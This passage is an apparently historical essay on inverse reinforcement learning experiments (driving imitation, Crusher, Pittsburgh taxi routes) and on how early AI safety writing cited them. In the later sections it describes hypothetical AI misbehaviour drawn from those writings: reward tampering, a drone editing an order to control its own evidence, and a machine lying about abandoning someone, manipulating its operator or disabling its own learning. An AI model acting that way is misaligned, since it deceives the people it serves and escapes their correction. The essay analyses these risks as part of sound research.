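The weights for the middle-lane style make less sense. They were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane and about −0.01 for driving off the road on either side. Nothing in the description ranks the left lane above the right, or driving off the road above both. With the middle lane closed, a car following these weights would drive off the road rather than change lanes. This fault never showed because the middle lane was always open, and the learned policy spent all its time there, as the demonstrator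 had. The experiment tested imitation on the highway used for the demonstrations, where it succeeded.

### Learning costs from a line on a map

Off-road robots commonly plan on a map that gives every square a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and then take the path with the lowest total cost. Engineers usually chose by hand how to turn sensor measurements, such as slope, colour and vegetation height, into costs, adjusting the numbers until the robot drove sensibly. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) proposed learning the costs from example paths instead.

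Their method looks for weights that make the example path cheaper than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how far the alternative strays from it. In outline, the program repeats a short cycle:

1. Plan the cheapest path between the example's start and goal under the current costs, with a discount on squares the teacher did not visit.
2. Add up the features along the planned path and along the teacher's path.
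3. Raise the cost of whatever the planned path has more of, lower the cost of whatever the teacher's path has more of, and plan again.

Reducing the penalties on the alternative paths makes it harder for the teacher's path to have the lowest total penalty. If it still does, it should also have the lowest total without the reduction.

In one test, the researchers took all the features from a satellite image, which they sorted into five classes of colour. They added blurred versions so that each square's features also described its surroundings. After training on a single example path that kept to a road, the planner followed roads in a part of the map it hadn't trained on, and after a single example that kept to the woods, it chose routes among the trees there. The evidence is a set of pictures that show this clearly.

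A further test used laser measurements from a helicopter sweep to compare maximum margin planning with two other methods. The first was a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move from nearby features. It was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time but still produced poor paths, because a path needs many correct moves in a row. At 85 per cent accuracy, if the errors were independent, the chance of getting 20 moves right would be about 4 per cent. In the second method, a trainer labelled regions of the map as low, medium or high cost. The resulting cost map looked correct, but its paths were clearly worse than those of maximum margin planning, possibly because someone who knows where to drive can still misjudge the cost to assign to each patch of ground.

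Unlike the highway simulator experiment, these tests used new terrain, so they show that imitation can carry over from one part of a map to another. Ratliff and colleagues claimed no more than that. They contrasted their approach with IRL, which assumes that the expert is pursuing some reward, and wrote that theirs "is agnostic about a real underlying MDP [Markov decision process] or reward function". They used costs to make a planner produce the right path.

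### Crusher and the demonstrators' mistakes

Researchers later used the method on real terrain to drive Crusher, a large experimental off-road robot that could cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) described more than 300 kilometres of autonomous driving with costs learned from overhead data. Their longer account, *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (2010), reported a total of over 600 kilometres in trials that the project's sponsor monitored.

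Part of the work used maps prepared in advance from satellite and aerial data. At one site of two square kilometres, an expert needed an hour to classify the terrain and tune its costs by hand, but 12 minutes to draw example paths for the learned map. The learned map also matched a separate set of test paths better. On a scale from 0 to 1, its error was 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the hand-tuned map. Silver and colleagues then drove Crusher over two courses, once with each kind of map. With the learned map it travelled slightly farther but incurred 23 per cent less cost on one course and 15 per cent less on the other. These costs were calculated by the vehicle's onboard system, which then used a cost function that engineers had tuned by hand. The researchers trusted this function because it had performed well in many earlier trials.

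Learned versions later replaced the hand-tuned onboard cost function too. Engineers had made 145 changes to that function's structure and more than 300 to its parameters over more than three years. The learned versions used about 3 kilometres of demonstrations, which took a few hours to collect. In over 150 kilometres of comparison trials, the best learned version drove slightly faster than the hand-tuned one (3.39 metres per second against 3.24), with no significant difference in safety stops.

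Another learned version needed twice as many safety stops as the hand-tuned one. The researchers had trained it with Crusher's long-range planner, which ignores the limits on how the vehicle can move. A fairly low cost on an obstacle is enough to make that planner take a detour, but the short-range planner that steers the vehicle needed higher costs to do the same. The right cost for a rock therefore depended on the planner as well as on the demonstrators' opinion of rocks, so such costs shouldn't be treated as a direct record of anyone's preferences.

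The demonstrations were also imperfect, and Silver and colleagues acknowledged that experts are sometimes "flat out wrong". An expert might steer needlessly far around an obstacle on open grass. Since a longer path over identical grass can never have the lowest total cost, the program keeps lowering the cost of grass towards zero, which spoils what it has learned from other examples. An expert might also drive into a dead end that wasn't visible at first, which looks deliberate in the recording.

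The researchers reduced these problems in three ways. They gave the terrain on the two paths equal total influence, so that a needlessly long example could not dominate. They let the program replace each example with a better path a short distance to either side. They also removed moments that fitted badly with the rest of the same drive. Dropping about 10 per cent of one demonstration slightly improved predictions of others. Each remedy treats driving that the program can't reproduce as the demonstrator's error. But the researchers acknowledged that the demonstrator might be right and the robot's sensors or planner inadequate, and suggested that an engineer look at the discarded moments.

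Crusher comes closer than the other projects to acting well for people in a new situation. It drove on ground its demonstrators had not covered, and the safety stops measured its success separately from how well it copied them. But the team had no single measure of good driving. Combining speed, wear and safety into one score would have required weighting them by hand, which Silver and colleagues called "the very problem this work seeks a solution to". The separate figures show that the best learned version drove well, but not whether it balanced speed and risk as its operators would have chosen.

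Crusher's learned costs covered terrain but not movement, such as a preference for gentle turns. The team left this for future work and noted that a Stanford group had looked at it briefly. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) gave a robotic car's planner a few demonstrated trajectories, from which their algorithm inferred the trade-offs between the planner's costs. They used demonstrations because showing a few good trajectories is often much easier than setting the trade-offs by hand, which the helicopter group that included Abbeel and Ng, both members of this team, had resorted to a year earlier. As with Crusher, the demonstrations set the standard for a good trade-off, so the experiment belongs with the studies of imitation.

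### A probability for every route

Maximum margin planning works best when some set of costs gives the demonstrated path clearly the lowest total cost. Ordinary drivers' routes seldom fit this condition, because the same person may take different routes on different days with no difference in circumstances that a researcher can measure. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handled this by giving every route a probability instead of looking for one best route.

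Ziebart and his colleagues began with the feature totals that Abbeel and Ng had matched. Their companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), gives an example of why matching totals isn't enough. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, a good model of the driver should do the same on average. But a model could reach those totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, when it drives in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges.

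To rule out such solutions, the researchers chose the probabilities with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. The resulting model matches the totals and otherwise favours no route over another. Write f(ζ) for the feature totals of a route ζ, and P(ζ) for its probability. The problem is to maximize

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

while keeping the probabilities summing to 1 and the average totals Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) equal to the driver's. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, μ for the sum and a list θ with one entry for each feature. Setting the derivative for each route to zero gives

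−log P(ζ) − 1 − μ − θ·f(ζ) = 0.

So the logarithm of a route's probability is a constant minus θ·f(ζ). The multipliers act as prices on the features, and θ·f(ζ) is the route's cost. Written out, the model is

P(ζ) = exp(−cost(ζ)) / Σ exp(−cost(ζ′)),

where the sum runs over all the routes ζ′ with the same start and destination. If there are two routes, costing 10 and 11, the driver takes the cheaper one about 73 per cent of the time and the other about 27 per cent. Only the difference matters, so costs of 100 and 101 give the same split. Two routes with equal costs are equally likely, and a route that costs 10 more than its rival almost never occurs. (A similar formula later became standard for people's comparisons between two pieces of behaviour.)

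The algorithm finds the weights that make the observed routes as probable as possible. At each step it raises the cost of features that the model predicts too often and lowers the cost of those it predicts too rarely. Suppose the toll-road driver pays the toll on 73 days out of 100. Fix the cost of a minute, a, at 1 and start with the cost of a unit of toll, b, at 0. The 10-minute toll road then costs 10 and the 14-minute free road costs 14, so the model predicts 98 payments. This is too many, so the algorithm raises b. When b reaches 1, the toll road costs 13 and the free road still costs 14, the model predicts 73 payments, and the fitting stops. For a road network the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

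A city has too many routes to list, so the program works backwards from the destination, adding up the weight of all the ways to finish the trip from each point, and then forwards from the start. Combining the two sums gives the expected use of every road. The method suits road navigation because each turn has a predictable result. Where actions have random results, Ziebart and colleagues also had to assume that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

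The model can accommodate imperfect drivers because it gives every route some probability, even an unlikely detour. A few detours among many sensible trips therefore shift the weights only a little. The model also removes one of the ambiguities in the toll-road example. Doubling both weights previously changed nothing, but here it doubles the gap between the two roads' scores and raises the probability of taking the better-scoring road from 73 to 88 per cent. The overall size of the weights now reflects how consistently a driver takes the better-scoring route.

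Watching for more days still does not remove the ambiguity that matters for new choices, because any a and b for which 4a − 3b = 1 will produce 73 payments in 100. Both a = b = 1 and a = 0.625 with b = 0.5 satisfy this equation. On the road where the same toll saves only 2 minutes, the equal weights predict payment on 27 per cent of days and the other pair on 44 per cent. As before, the researcher needs to observe trips between other places to tell the two pairs apart.

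The model also assumes that mistakes are random and that worse mistakes are rarer. A driver who misses the same quick turning every morning doesn't fit that pattern, and the algorithm treats the habit as evidence of a reason to avoid the turning. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* attributes the variation left in its model to influences on route choice that the model doesn't observe. The randomness therefore covers both drivers' mistakes and good reasons that the researchers didn't measure, and the model can't distinguish them.

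### What 25 taxi drivers' routes showed

The data came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years. GPS devices recorded their driving for 12 weeks, over more than 3,000 hours and 100,000 miles. The researchers matched the recordings to a map with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions between them, and split the recordings into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the rest for training and the remaining 7,403 for testing.

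The model had 22 features. They measured the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed category and on roads with each number of lanes, and counted five kinds of transition, such as going straight or making a hard right turn. The researchers gave each method a trip's start and destination, then compared the most likely route under that method with the one the driver took.

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of distance | Average log probability |
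|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Turn-by-turn model | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Cheapest route under the turn-by-turn model's costs | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model did best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements were statistically significant, though they were not large. Assuming that cab drivers take the fastest route matched 72 per cent of the distance they drove, and the maximum entropy model matched about 6 percentage points more. It beat the best other model that learned costs by about 1 point, or 2 points on the stricter measure.

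The last column, which measures how much probability each model gave to the route the driver took, shows a bigger difference. The gap of 1.06 means that the maximum entropy model typically gave that route nearly three times as much probability as the turn-by-turn model did. The turn-by-turn model sets the probability of each turn at a junction according to the cost of the best route onwards. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first turn, it gives the separate route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, and these figures may change on the return trip. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third in both directions.

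*Navigate Like a Cabbie* reports higher scores on routes from the same drivers, with 82.6 per cent of distance matched and 61.0 per cent of trips matched closely. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the researchers trained this model on 80 per cent of the routes and added many features, including the time of day, the day of the week, and reports of accidents, congestion and closures. The fastest-route method scored 72.5 and 44.0 per cent on the same test. A simpler statistical model, which chose routes from the turns drivers had made before on the way to similar destinations, scored at most 62.5 and 30.1 per cent, largely because it had few or no examples for many trips.

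The researchers also gave each road segment its own feature to capture whatever the other features missed. This is sensible for prediction, since the model can then account for cab drivers avoiding a particular street. But the feature doesn't explain why they avoid it, and it adds no information about streets that no cab in the data had a chance to use.

When the destination was known, the model predicted the driver's next turn correctly 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 86.2 per cent for the best simpler model and 46.4 per cent for guessing. Without the information about time and traffic, it was still correct 91.0 per cent of the time. The model could also predict the destination from the beginning of a trip. After a tenth of the route, its estimate was off by 6.7 kilometres on average, compared with 7.7 for an existing system called Predestination, but after 60 per cent of the route,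 Predestination was slightly more accurate.

### From predicting drivers to advising them

All of these scores measure prediction. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues later reviewed the work in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* and described their aim as a model for predicting human decisions. They also wanted to build navigation devices that would recommend routes, and recommending a route is a small case of acting on somebody's behalf. But they didn't test the recommendations. They explained in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* that they evaluated predictions instead because the quality of a recommendation is difficult to assess.

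The predictions would transfer easily to advice if drivers all wanted much the same thing and usually got it, but the researchers' own survey suggests that drivers' preferences differ. In the survey, 21 students who regularly drove in the city said which of several routes between familiar places they preferred in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. For the trip they knew best, no more than eight students preferred the same route in any situation, and only six kept the same choice throughout. Four commercial mapping services recommended three different routes for the same trip.

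The taxi model, by contrast, used one set of weights for all 25 drivers in the published tests, although the method could fit a separate set for each driver. The shared weights describe the group's average behaviour, which may not match any one driver's preferences.

The researchers asked the cab drivers what influenced their routes. The drivers rated accidents, construction and the time of day highest, with sporting events close behind and weather some way below. Their answers helped the researchers decide which features to add. Nobody showed the drivers the finished weights, or a route the model ranked above the one they had driven, and asked whether they agreed. Doing so would have taken little effort, and it would have tested how well the model could advise drivers.

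An adviser would also use the weights differently. When the model predicts a driver's route, it gives each route, good or bad, a probability in proportion to how often people take it. An adviser would recommend the route that the weights rank best and treat every departure from it as a mistake. This advice is better than the driver's own choice if the departure was a slip, but worse if the driver had a reason that the features don't cover, such as avoiding a school at three in the afternoon. A prediction score can't distinguish the two cases, because in both the driver took a route that the model ranked below the best one.

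Ziebart and colleagues expected ordinary drivers to choose less efficient routes than cab drivers, which would make their routes somewhat harder to predict. They also expected ordinary drivers to visit fewer places, which would make their destinations much easier to predict. A device trained on cab drivers might therefore predict a commuter's route less accurately than a cab driver's, but still give the commuter excellent directions.

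## Safety texts that cited the theory and not the robots, 2011 to 2015

By 2010, anyone arguing that machines could learn human values could have cited the helicopters, the off-road robot Crusher or the model of Pittsburgh's taxi drivers.

The first AI safety texts on value learning made little use of robot learning experiments as evidence that values can be learned. The earliest argued for value learning without relying on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Two papers from 2015 did suggest IRL, but they cited only the theoretical work on it from 1998 and 2000. Notes written in these years for an online reading group do mention a flying robot that had learned from a teacher.

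### An agent unsure of its own goal

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) starts by objecting that a reinforcement learner pursues its reward, whatever its designers meant the reward to stand for. If the reward is a customer's thanks, a very capable agent might get more thanks by threatening people than by serving them well. Dewey concluded that highly intelligent agents of this kind would often have goals that conflict with people's goals.

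His alternative, which he called a value learner, is the agent with a pool of possible utility functions. Its designers also supply a rule for judging how probable each function is, given everything the agent has seen and done. Write h for the agent's history so far, h′ for a complete history that might follow, and U for a utility function in the pool. The agent gives each available action the score

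Σ P(h′ | h, action) × [Σ P(U | h′) U(h′)]

and takes the action with the highest score. The outer sum runs over possible futures. The inner sum runs over the utility functions, each weighted by the probability it would have if that future came about.

A short commentary, *Value learners & wireheading*, illustrates the rule with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to the customer's workplace or home. Suppose one possible utility function gives 8 points for delivery to the workplace, the other gives 10 points for delivery to the home, and neither gives anything for the wrong address. If the drone puts the probability of the workplace at 60 per cent, flying straight there scores 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, and flying straight to the home scores 0.4 × 10 = 4. Asking the customer first loses a point for the delay but scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.8, so the drone asks. It treats the customer's reply as evidence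 about the goal, whereas a reinforcement learner would treat a pleasing reply as the goal itself.

The design depends on a rule for what counts as evidence, which the designers have to supply. If the drone can edit the customer's order, and the rule accepts whatever address the order contains, the drone could change the address to the home and then be certain that the customer wants the sandwich there. This plan scores 10, which is more than asking scores. If the rule gives no weight to text that the drone wrote itself, the drone learns nothing from editing the order, and the plan scores 4.8 at best. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out conditions under which this kind of problem arises and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

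IRL is one way to supply part of the rule that Dewey left open, and driving research had produced a candidate for that part by 2008. The taxi researchers' model gives the probability of a route for any set of weights, and Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of the weights given the route. Suppose that, in the toll-road example, each minute counts 1 against a route and each unit of toll counts either 0.5 or 1, with equal probability. The driver then refuses to pay a toll of 3 to save 2 minutes. Under the model, the probability of refusing is 38 per cent if the toll weight is 0.5 and 73 per cent if it is 1, so the probability that the weight is 1 rises from 50 to 66 per cent.

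Dewey compared two definitions of an agent and claimed that only one of them gives the agent a reason to find out what people value. A helicopter that had learned to fly from a pilot would neither support nor undermine that claim, so his argument didn't need the example. Armstrong credited the idea of learning values to Dewey and to a 2012 paper by Goertzel and Pitt. When he introduced the idea, he offered as a precedent the way children learn values.

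### Learning preferences without IRL

Much of the early writing on the subject came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California concerned with the risks of AI more capable than people. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explained why MIRI's researchers expected hand-written values to fail. The paper describes an imaginary, all-powerful genie that enforces whatever moral principles it receives, exactly as stated. A genie told to minimize suffering might painlessly kill everyone, and one told to satisfy people's desires might rewire their brains so that they want only to lie on the ground.

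Muehlhauser and Helm were also wary of machines that learn ethical principles from examples. They quoted a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The network did well at first but failed on new pictures. Somebody then noticed that all the original tank pictures came from a sunny day and all the others from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize shadows. Muehlhauser and Helm feared that a very powerful machine would generalize just as badly from moral examples, and would also create situations unlike any in its training.

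They recommended aiming for the values people would hold if they knew more and had thought longer. As a first step, they suggested extracting a person's utility function from behaviour and brain activity, which is close to what IRL researchers were trying to do. But they took their methods from a neighbouring field, preference learning, and in particular from a 2004 paper by Nielsen and Jensen. They credited it with the first practical algorithms for learning a utility function from choices that may be inconsistent. Their eleven pages of references include Dewey, but no work on IRL or on robots that learned from people.

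Nielsen and Jensen treated inconsistent choices as random departures from a true utility function, much as the taxi model treats odd routes. Muehlhauser and Helm thought that neuroscience could do better. They drew on evidence that the brain values actions in at least two ways, by habit and by working out the consequences, and suggested that only the deliberate system might contain values that people would endorse. Researchers would then try to predict when habit had overruled deliberation. For the driver who misses a quicker turning every morning, they would attribute the missed turning to habit rather than to a dislike of the quicker street. This would account for habits better than treating them as random noise. Muehlhauser and Helm called their proposal a preliminary step.

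The evidence these texts cited came mostly from psychology. In one experiment, researchers asked men to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed some of them the photograph they had rejected. Most of them didn't notice and readily explained why they had preferred that face. This complicates any test of value learning that compares inferred preferences with people's own accounts of what they want, because people can misreport a choice they made moments earlier. The helicopter engineers seldom faced this problem, because they could check whether a flip stayed in one place without relying on the pilot's account.

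### Bostrom's envelope and a reading group's quadcopter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought value learning to a much larger audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He explained it with a thought experiment in which someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and gives an AI the goal of realizing whatever values the paper describes. The AI can't open the envelope, but it can form theories about the contents, act on the most likely ones, and look for better evidence. This is Dewey's design in everyday terms. As in the original, someone still has to define what the envelope stands for and what counts as evidence about it.

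An online reading group worked through the book from 2014 into 2015. Its notes on the first part of the chapter, *Superintelligence 20*, list five other ways Bostrom considered of giving an AI values:

- writing the values by hand
- evolving agents and selecting those with good values
- reinforcement learning
- having the AI acquire values from experience, as people seem to
- starting with temporary values and replacing them once the AI understands enough

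The organizers mention IRL in their own notes below the group's summary of the chapter, which doesn't mention it. They describe IRL and "goal inference" as ways for machines to discover goals by observing actions, and say these "could be useful" for giving machines human goals.

The following week's notes covered value learning itself and recommended Dewey's paper as the main work on the subject. They also pointed to robots, with links to a quadcopter "using inverse reinforcement learning to infer what its teacher wants it to do" and to a robot that used goal inference to help someone build a toy.

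The organizers presented the two robots only as examples from related fields and didn't argue that a method that works on a quadcopter would work on human values. Still, the wording is generous if the quadcopter learned the way the Stanford helicopters did. Those helicopters worked out which path the pilot had meant to fly, so they learned what the pilot wanted only in the sense that a dance student learns which steps the teacher wants.

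The notes also quote a critic of the book, Ernest Davis, who thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty. Davis argued that a superintelligent AI would need to understand human morality well to deal with people, and he saw no technical obstacle to making it follow that morality. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people, all now dead, and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The AI would learn their views from their biographies. He specified dead people because Bostrom would otherwise object that the AI might manipulate their preferences, which is much the same worry as in the example of the drone that edits the order. Davis disagreed with MIRI's researchers about the difficulty, but he did not use robot experiments as evidence either. He proposed that the AI learn values from written records rather than from people's demonstrations.

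### Russell on Edge

Stuart Russell had posed the problem of IRL in 1998 and had already written about the risks of advanced AI by late 2014. In a comment on the website Edge that November, he warned that human values are very difficult to pin down, and that a capable machine with slightly wrong goals could do irreversible damage. He called for AI that is provably aligned with human values, and compared the problem to containment in nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers treat as part of their job. The comment mentions neither IRL nor any experiment on learning from people.

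Its most technical passage reached the safety literature quickly. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, quotes Russell's warning that a system which optimizes some variables and ignores the rest "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Suppose a car learns a reward function from the toll-paying driver, with minutes and tolls as the only features, and then gets control of its own speed. Driving faster always saves time and doesn't raise the tolls, so the best plan is to drive as fast as possible, although the driver never drove that way.

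Soares compares this to a theorem about linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under given limits. If a linear score has a best value, that value occurs at a corner of the space of possibilities, which is by definition an extreme point. The robotics experiments seldom exposed such errors because they gave the program few options. The taxi model, for example, could choose only among the roads on a map. The simulated car whose weights ranked driving off the road above changing lanes had such an error, but it stayed hidden as long as the middle lane was open.

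Russell did propose IRL soon afterwards, in his answer to Edge's annual question for 2015, which calls "a form of inverse reinforcement learning" one possible way to align machines with people. In his example, a household robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about when coffee is desirable, while a robot with an English owner learns that tea is desirable in all circumstances. Russell stresses that neither robot comes to want a drink itself, since its job is to help the owner get one.

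Both robots are imaginary. Self-driving cars appear in the same answer, but as a reason to do the research: cars and household robots will soon have to share many human values, so companies have a financial incentive to solve the problem. Russell gives four other reasons for optimism:

- People have left an enormous record of their actions and, just as important, of their attitudes to those actions.
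- Machines can share what they learn about the values that people have in common.
- Learning values doesn't seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.
- A cautious machine that starts out unsure about human values could question people and study their history at length before doing anything serious.

The last of these resembles Dewey's value learner, with IRL as one source of its evidence. The driving experiments would have been directly relevant to the claim about difficulty. They give it some support, since the taxi model learned drivers' habits about as readily as one might learn any regular pattern. They also give a reason to doubt it, because even endless observations of the same choice would not show how a driver weighs time against tolls.

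Russell acknowledged that the problem was hard. He described people as inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, with values that vary from place to place. He added that nobody yet understood how much more dangerous small errors in a machine's values become as the machine gets better at making decisions. He makes much the same case in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, his slides for a talk of uncertain date, where he supports IRL with only the word "theorems" and a phrase about "probably approximately aligned learning".

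### The friend in hiding

Soares, also at MIRI, discussed IRL briefly but seriously in a paper with the same title, *The Value Learning Problem*. A note announcing the paper describes it as the last of six supporting the institute's technical agenda and says it offers "some early thoughts". The version that MIRI published as a technical report in 2015 cites one work on IRL, Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, and no work on robots that learned from demonstrations.

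Soares does cite an experiment with real hardware, as an example of what can go wrong. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. On an abstract model of the circuit board, the algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator. On the real board, it turned the printed tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. Soares used this to argue that an optimizer may exploit possibilities its designers never thought of.

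He also retold the tank story with the weather reversed, so that the empty woods were photographed in sunny weather and the tanks in cloudy weather. He and Muehlhauser and Helm all cite the same 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. The mix-up doesn't affect the lesson, but it suggests that these writers treated the story as an illustration rather than a finding whose details needed checking. Neither text includes an example of a robot that had learned successfully from a person, which would have illustrated the opposite point.

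Most of Soares's paper concerns a different approach, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and a machine learns to rate new ones. He saw several obstacles. The machine might remove its own learning system if it expected further lessons to lower its ratings of outcomes it currently favours. Its picture of the world might also change so much that the labels no longer apply. A machine trained to make diamonds, defined as certain arrangements of carbon atoms, might adopt a new physics that describes only protons, neutrons and electrons, and then fail to find any carbon. And the labelled examples might leave out something everyone took for granted, such as the fact that a smiling figure is a happy person only if it has a mind.

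Soares wanted the machine to notice such gaps and ask about them, but it is hard to know which gaps matter. He imagined a machine that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only after the programmers have lost interest.

A machine with a good model of people would have some idea which questions mattered, and IRL could help it build one. Soares classed IRL as a "do what I mean" approach, because the machine tries to identify another agent's reward function and then maximize it. But he warned that "existing IRL formalizations do not capture the full problem". Suppose an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The machine could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the money it saved on making the operator's life more pleasant.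 If the operator trusts the report, everything the operator sees is at least as good in the second case. Most people who knew the facts would still choose to have the friend taken to safety.

The objection is a good one against any method that infers preferences only over what people observe. It applies less neatly to Ng and Russell's mathematics, which assigns rewards to states of the world and not to reports about them. Their simplest setting avoids the problem by assuming that nothing about the state is hidden, so no report can be false. Researchers on the helicopter and driving projects had little reason to question that kind of assumption, because the pilot could see the helicopter and misreporting its position would not have helped any program.

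Soares also warned that a machine able to influence the operator it is modelling might make the operator's preferences easier to satisfy, instead of satisfying the ones the operator has. He pointed out that forbidding such influence won't work, because even asking a question affects the person who answers it. He still considered further research on IRL a possible "good start", but he did not imply that anyone had shown it to work on people.

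### A research agenda and its bibliography

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015, contains the best-known endorsement of IRL from this period. It grew out of a conference on the future of AI and was the basis for an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed.

Russell and his co-authors discuss learning values in one paragraph. They begin by saying that values are hard to write by hand, and give the example of a utility function that covers an entire body of law. They then repeat Dewey's 2011 objection that a capable reinforcement learner may try to seize control of its own reward signal. For these reasons, they turn to systems that acquire values while they run. They write that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) "may offer a viable approach", in which a system infers the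 preferences of a "rational or nearly rational actor" by watching that actor's behavior.

That sentence cites Russell's 1998 paper and Ng and Russell's 2000 paper in support. They show that the problem can be stated precisely and that algorithms can solve versions of it. They don't show that the algorithms recover what a real person wants, and the 2000 paper is a standard source for the finding that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The word "may" therefore matches the references fairly well. The phrase about near-rationality also mentions one of the method's main assumptions, although the paragraph doesn't discuss how badly people might violate it.

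The next sentence mentions alternatives to IRL that would make different assumptions about how people think, and cites a 2005 paper by Chu and Ghahramani on learning preferences from comparisons between pairs of options. In 2015 this approach looked like a minor variation.

The article does mention real machines, and its opening lists autonomous vehicles and legged locomotion among AI's successes as evidence that the technology is advancing. Russell and colleagues later ask who should be liable if self-driving cars halve the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads but manufacturers still face 20,000 lawsuits. They also ask how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. Researchers use IRL to try to learn this kind of trade-off from drivers, but Russell and colleagues raise it as a question for lawyers, ethicists and the public, and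 don't mention that anybody had tried to learn such trade-offs from driving.

Russell and colleagues also cite a paper on robots and ethics, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, by Winfield, Blum and Liu. The citation appears in a passage on how to verify that a robotic system will behave as its designers intended, well away from the paragraph on learning values.

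## Safety papers that cited the robots, late 2015 to 2017

In 2016, prominent AI safety papers began to cite research on robot learning. They rarely used it to argue that machines can learn values. Some took algorithms from it, and some used robots to illustrate a danger. Only one used the helicopters as evidence that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works, and it added a warning immediately afterwards.

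The helicopter claim comes from *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a list of eight research problems by four researchers at MIRI. The danger appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of five problems concerning accidents, written for machine-learning researchers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recasts IRL as a game between a person and a robot. Stuart Russell co-wrote it, as did Pieter Abbeel, who had helped build the helicopters. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), which first appeared in late 2015, cites no robots. The researchers tried to infer what people want when they give in to temptation or act on false beliefs.

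| Paper | Robots and robot research mentioned | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Helicopter aerobatics, a robot arm | Evidence that IRL has worked |
| Amodei and colleagues | Robot helicopters in general | Example of dangerous exploration |
| Amodei and colleagues | A 2005 paper by Abbeel and Ng, a robot arm | Ways to explore less |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The 2004, 2006 and 2008 methods from driving research | Source of algorithms |
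| Evans and colleagues | None | None |

### "Human-level performance"

Taylor and colleagues mention the helicopters in a passage about imitation. They thought it close to impossible to write a complete objective for a powerful AI by hand, and hard to be confident that a machine had learned the right one. They therefore considered having the machine do what a trusted person would have done after some time to think, which led them to review methods for imitating people. They reported that IRL had been "successfully applied to autonomous helicopter control, achieving human-level performance", citing the 2010 paper by Abbeel, Coates and Ng.

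The claim about performance is fair and even a little modest, since the pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had. The claim about the method is less accurate. Two sentences earlier, the MIRI researchers describe IRL as learning the reward function that the demonstrator is approximately optimizing, but the helicopter program estimated the path the pilot meant to fly, and engineers chose the reward weights. Someone who knew only this summary would probably think that a program had worked out the pilot's trade-offs. The inaccuracy matters little in a passage about imitation, because the helicopters did imitate their pilot very well.

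In the next sentence, they warned that IRL "may not scale safely" because it assumes that demonstrators are optimizing a reward function, when people are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". The first three faults make a person's goals hard to infer from behaviour. Immorality is a different problem, because a program could infer an immoral person's goals perfectly and still learn bad ones. Neither problem mattered much in the experiments where an expert pilot demonstrated loops.

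They also doubted that imitation would work for the hardest tasks, such as designing a new kind of jet engine. To imitate an engineer, a machine might need a detailed model of the engineer's psychology, and building that model could be harder than teaching the machine engineering directly.

Another of their eight problems is more relevant to what behaviour leaves undetermined. They wanted a learner to notice when its data fit several explanations and to ask a person which one is right. They illustrated this with a third version of the story about the army's tank-spotting network. In this version, the network is supposed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

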